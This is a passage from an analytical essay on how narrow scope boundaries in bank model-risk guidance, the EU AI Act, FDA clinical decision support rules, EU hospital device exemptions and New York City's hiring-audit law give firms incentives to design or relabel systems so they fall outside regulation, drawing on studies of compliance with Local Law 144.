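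### What counts as a model in a US bank

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and other agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet that adds up a customer's debts. They also exclude deterministic rules, which always give the same result for the same input, unless such theories underpin the rules' design or use.

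That last condition is hard to check. A bank might refuse every applicant whose debts exceed 45% of income. The rule is not a model if a manager chose 45% because it seemed prudent, but it may well be one if an analyst chose it by fitting default rates to past loans, because statistics then underpin the design. The software is identical in both cases, so an examiner would need a record of how the number was chosen, and a bank that considers the rule exempt has little reason to keep one. A scorecard still counts as a model even though a loan officer can add up the points by hand, because the points come from a statistical model.

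The agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a boosted-tree model that a bank uses to sort customers' spending into categories. If the bank switches to a language model for the same job, the guidance no longer applies, even though the language model is probably harder to test and explain.

A bank would gain little from making that switch just to escape the guidance. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for whatever it leaves out. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its generative AI. Those questions would be less familiar to the bank than the ones it avoided.

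### Whether logistic regression is an AI system

The AI Act applies to an "AI system", which it defines as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. If logistic regression falls outside that definition, a lender could avoid all the high-risk duties for credit scoring by keeping its old model. In the comparisons described earlier, the lender would give up between almost nothing and about 5 points of AUC.

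The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), first published in February 2025 and formally adopted in July, leave it unclear whether a regression model is an AI system. They exclude systems that improve, speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean that regression itself is excluded. It could also mean that the exclusion covers only tools that speed up such calculations, in which case a credit model built with regression is still an AI system.

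The Commission's reasoning partly supports each reading. It says that the excluded models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and that many years of established use may be a sign of this. Lenders have used logistic regression for decades. But the Commission also says that basic data processing follows fixed human instructions, with no learning at any stage, whereas a regression learns its coefficients from past loans. The examples in this passage, weather simulation and satellite bandwidth, have little in common with deciding who gets a loan.

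Commentators also disagreed about whether the Commission's guidelines exclude logistic regression. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on it. The Irish civil liberties group ICCL argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that regression is covered except when it serves mathematical optimisation. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), on the legal blog Data Protection Report, found no obvious logic in which examples were included and which were excluded. In November 2025, Singh and colleagues wrote in the ECB's newsletter that the status of logistic regression was still unclear. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

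A lender that relies on the exclusion therefore takes a legal risk. The risk is probably greater if it trains boosted trees and distils them into a logistic regression. The Commission looks at both how a system is built and how it is used, and a feature of the definition need not be present in both. A distilled scorecard might look just like an ordinary one, but the lender would find it harder to argue that no AI was involved.

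If the exclusion covers credit scoring, it would be the strongest incentive in these rules to build simpler models. It would also exempt a regression with 500 inputs from the Act's checks, even if the model was very hard to understand and lenders used it to refuse many people.

### Narrow and preparatory tasks

Some AI systems used in high-risk areas can still escape the high-risk duties. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does one of four things:

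- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- looks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing the human assessment
- prepares material for an assessment, for example by translating it

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically uses personal data to evaluate things such as their finances or performance at work. A credit-scoring model does this, so it can't qualify.

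A recruitment company can more easily build software that falls outside the rules. Ranking applicants counts as profiling, but software that only copies job titles and dates from CVs into a table could reasonably be considered preparatory. The company could drop the ranking feature and let its customers sort the table by years of experience. A recruiter who sorts the table and interviews the top 20 is still ranking applicants, and nobody has tested that ranking for bias.

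Legislators seem to have expected some companies to try this. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before the system goes on sale and give them to the authorities on request. The authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the duties. The high-risk duties have not begun, so no company has needed the exemption yet.

### Clinical software that a doctor can check

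US device law rewards explainable design more directly. In 2016, Congress removed some software that advises health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the 29 January version.

To qualify, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result. It must support a health professional's judgment rather than replace it. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

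For the last test, the FDA recommends that the developer identify the inputs, describe in plain language how the algorithm works and what data it is based on, and report how well it performed in validation. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient, including any that are missing. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and the FDA lists machine learning among the acceptable methods.

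One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's report. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA still treats it as a device because doctors can't tell which information it uses, don't have enough detail on the development and validation data, and can't see which variables most influenced a recommendation.

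All three faults concern disclosure, so the developer could apparently take the same model outside device regulation by fixing them. That could save months of waiting for a 510(k) decision. The third fault would be easy to fix with a scorecard. With boosted trees, the developer would need a post-hoc explanation, and the guidance doesn't say how accurate that explanation must be. The exemption therefore gives developers some reason to choose interpretable models but doesn't require them.

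Other design changes can move a product across the boundary. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for the products on the left below, each of which gives a doctor a single recommendation or estimate, provided they meet the other tests. It does intend to regulate those on the right.

| Device rules not enforced | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
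| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the image |
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms and past treatment | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |

The first and last rows reflect the FDA's view that a doctor making an urgent decision has no time to review the reasoning. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

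The head-scan software from earlier sections can't use the exemption because it analyses images, however well its maker explains how the software works. But a radiologist's written report counts as medical information, and so does a summary of the output of a legally marketed image-reading tool. A developer might therefore build on another company's authorised tool and keep its own product outside device review.

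The law firm Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises developers who want to stay outside device regulation to design their software to meet the FDA's criteria and to invest in clear labelling and interfaces. This is good evidence that developers have an incentive to design for exemption, but it doesn't show how many took the advice.

Congress presumably wanted better explanations. But the FDA does not check an exempt product's explanations before the product goes on sale. The doctor becomes the only reviewer, and the FDA warns that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions.

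### Software that hospitals make for themselves

EU device law exempts hospitals from the usual conformity assessment for devices they make and use themselves. The exemption currently applies only if no equivalent device is commercially available and the hospital does not sell the device or transfer it to another legal entity. A hospital could use this exemption for a model that predicts complications in a rare group of patients that no company sees as a market.

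The European Commission's December 2025 proposal would widen the exemption in order to cut hospitals' paperwork, encourage research and help patients who have no commercial alternative. Under the main changes that Freyer and colleagues describe, hospitals could pass a device on to other health institutions if public health, patient safety or patient health justified it. If a company later brought out an equivalent, the hospital could keep using its own version for ten years.

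Freyer and colleagues doubt that these conditions would restrain software. Every medical device is meant to serve patient health, so almost any transfer could meet that test. A developer can also add a feature and argue that nothing equivalent is on the market.

Their most serious warning is that commercial suppliers could use the exemption too. A company might write the head-scan software and have a hospital put it into service under the hospital's own responsibility and quality system. The software would then reach patients without the company going through a conformity assessment. Companies would have a considerable incentive to do this, given how much device makers report paying for certification.

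This is a prediction about a proposal that was still before legislators in late August 2026. The group that made the prediction includes an employee of Philips, which might have to compete with hospital-made software. But the prediction follows fairly directly from the proposed conditions, and the remedy is modest. Freyer and colleagues want oversight in proportion to risk, and they want hospitals to have real control over the devices they take responsibility for.

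### New York City's hiring law

The best evidence of what companies do at the boundary of a rule's scope comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers that use certain automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on their website and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

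The law covers machine learning tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. A tool meets that test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives the score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and references 20%, the tool is exempt. If the score's weight rises to 41% and the interview's falls to 39%, the employer needs an audit. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and an outsider can't see the weights that determine those duties.

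Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how the law worked in practice. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list mainly of firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work.

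| Employers | Number | Audit reports found | Notices to candidates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. The employer may use no such tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and kept the result private, sent its notices by email, or posted the documents where the students didn't find them. An employer that uses no such tool is acting lawfully and one that keeps its audit private is in breach, but an outsider can't tell which is which. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

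They also emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law didn't apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City in order to comply.

By its own account, that last employer changed its practice to stay outside an audit requirement. The 23 denials are weaker evidence of such changes. Some of those employers may never have used a covered tool, and others may have kept one but reduced its official weight. None is known to have redesigned its software.

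There is better evidence that some employers hid results. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors interviewed for a companion study had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The published audits also look unusually good. US authorities often treat it as a sign of possible discrimination when a group's selection rate is below 80% of the most-selected group's rate, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 80%. Yet auditors in the companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail this test.

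Publishing a bad result could also be riskier than breaking the law. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a federal discrimination case can cost far more.

Later counts were similar. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, although much of that software may fall outside the law.

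The city's own enforcers also struggled to identify breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits (state comptroller's notice, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, where the city had found one.

### Why regulators draw narrow boundaries

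Regulators have sensible reasons for excluding some systems from their rules. If US bank supervisors counted every spreadsheet as a model, validators would have less time for the models that decide who gets credit. Detailed guidance on language models could also be out of date before banks implemented it. The European Commission says the AI Act concentrates on the systems with the most significant risks and leaves the vast majority unregulated. Wright and colleagues accept that New York's narrow test may even do some good if it leads employers to rely less on automated scores.

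Wright and colleagues would instead define a covered tool by its purpose. Any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking would need an audit, whatever technique it uses and however much it officially counts in the decision. This would remove most of the incentive to redesign a tool or relabel its role. It would also cover a small firm's spreadsheet that adds up points for qualifications, and the firm might struggle to afford an annual independent audit.

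A less burdensome remedy is to keep the narrow boundary but require a record from anyone who claims to be outside it. The AI Act does this for systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks. If New York required each employer to file a short statement naming its hiring software and the weight it gives the score, enforcers could at least distinguish employers that claim an exemption from those that say nothing. The AI Act has the same gap at an earlier step, when a company decides whether its software is an AI system at all. A lender that decides its logistic regression is not an AI system has no duty under the Act to record why.
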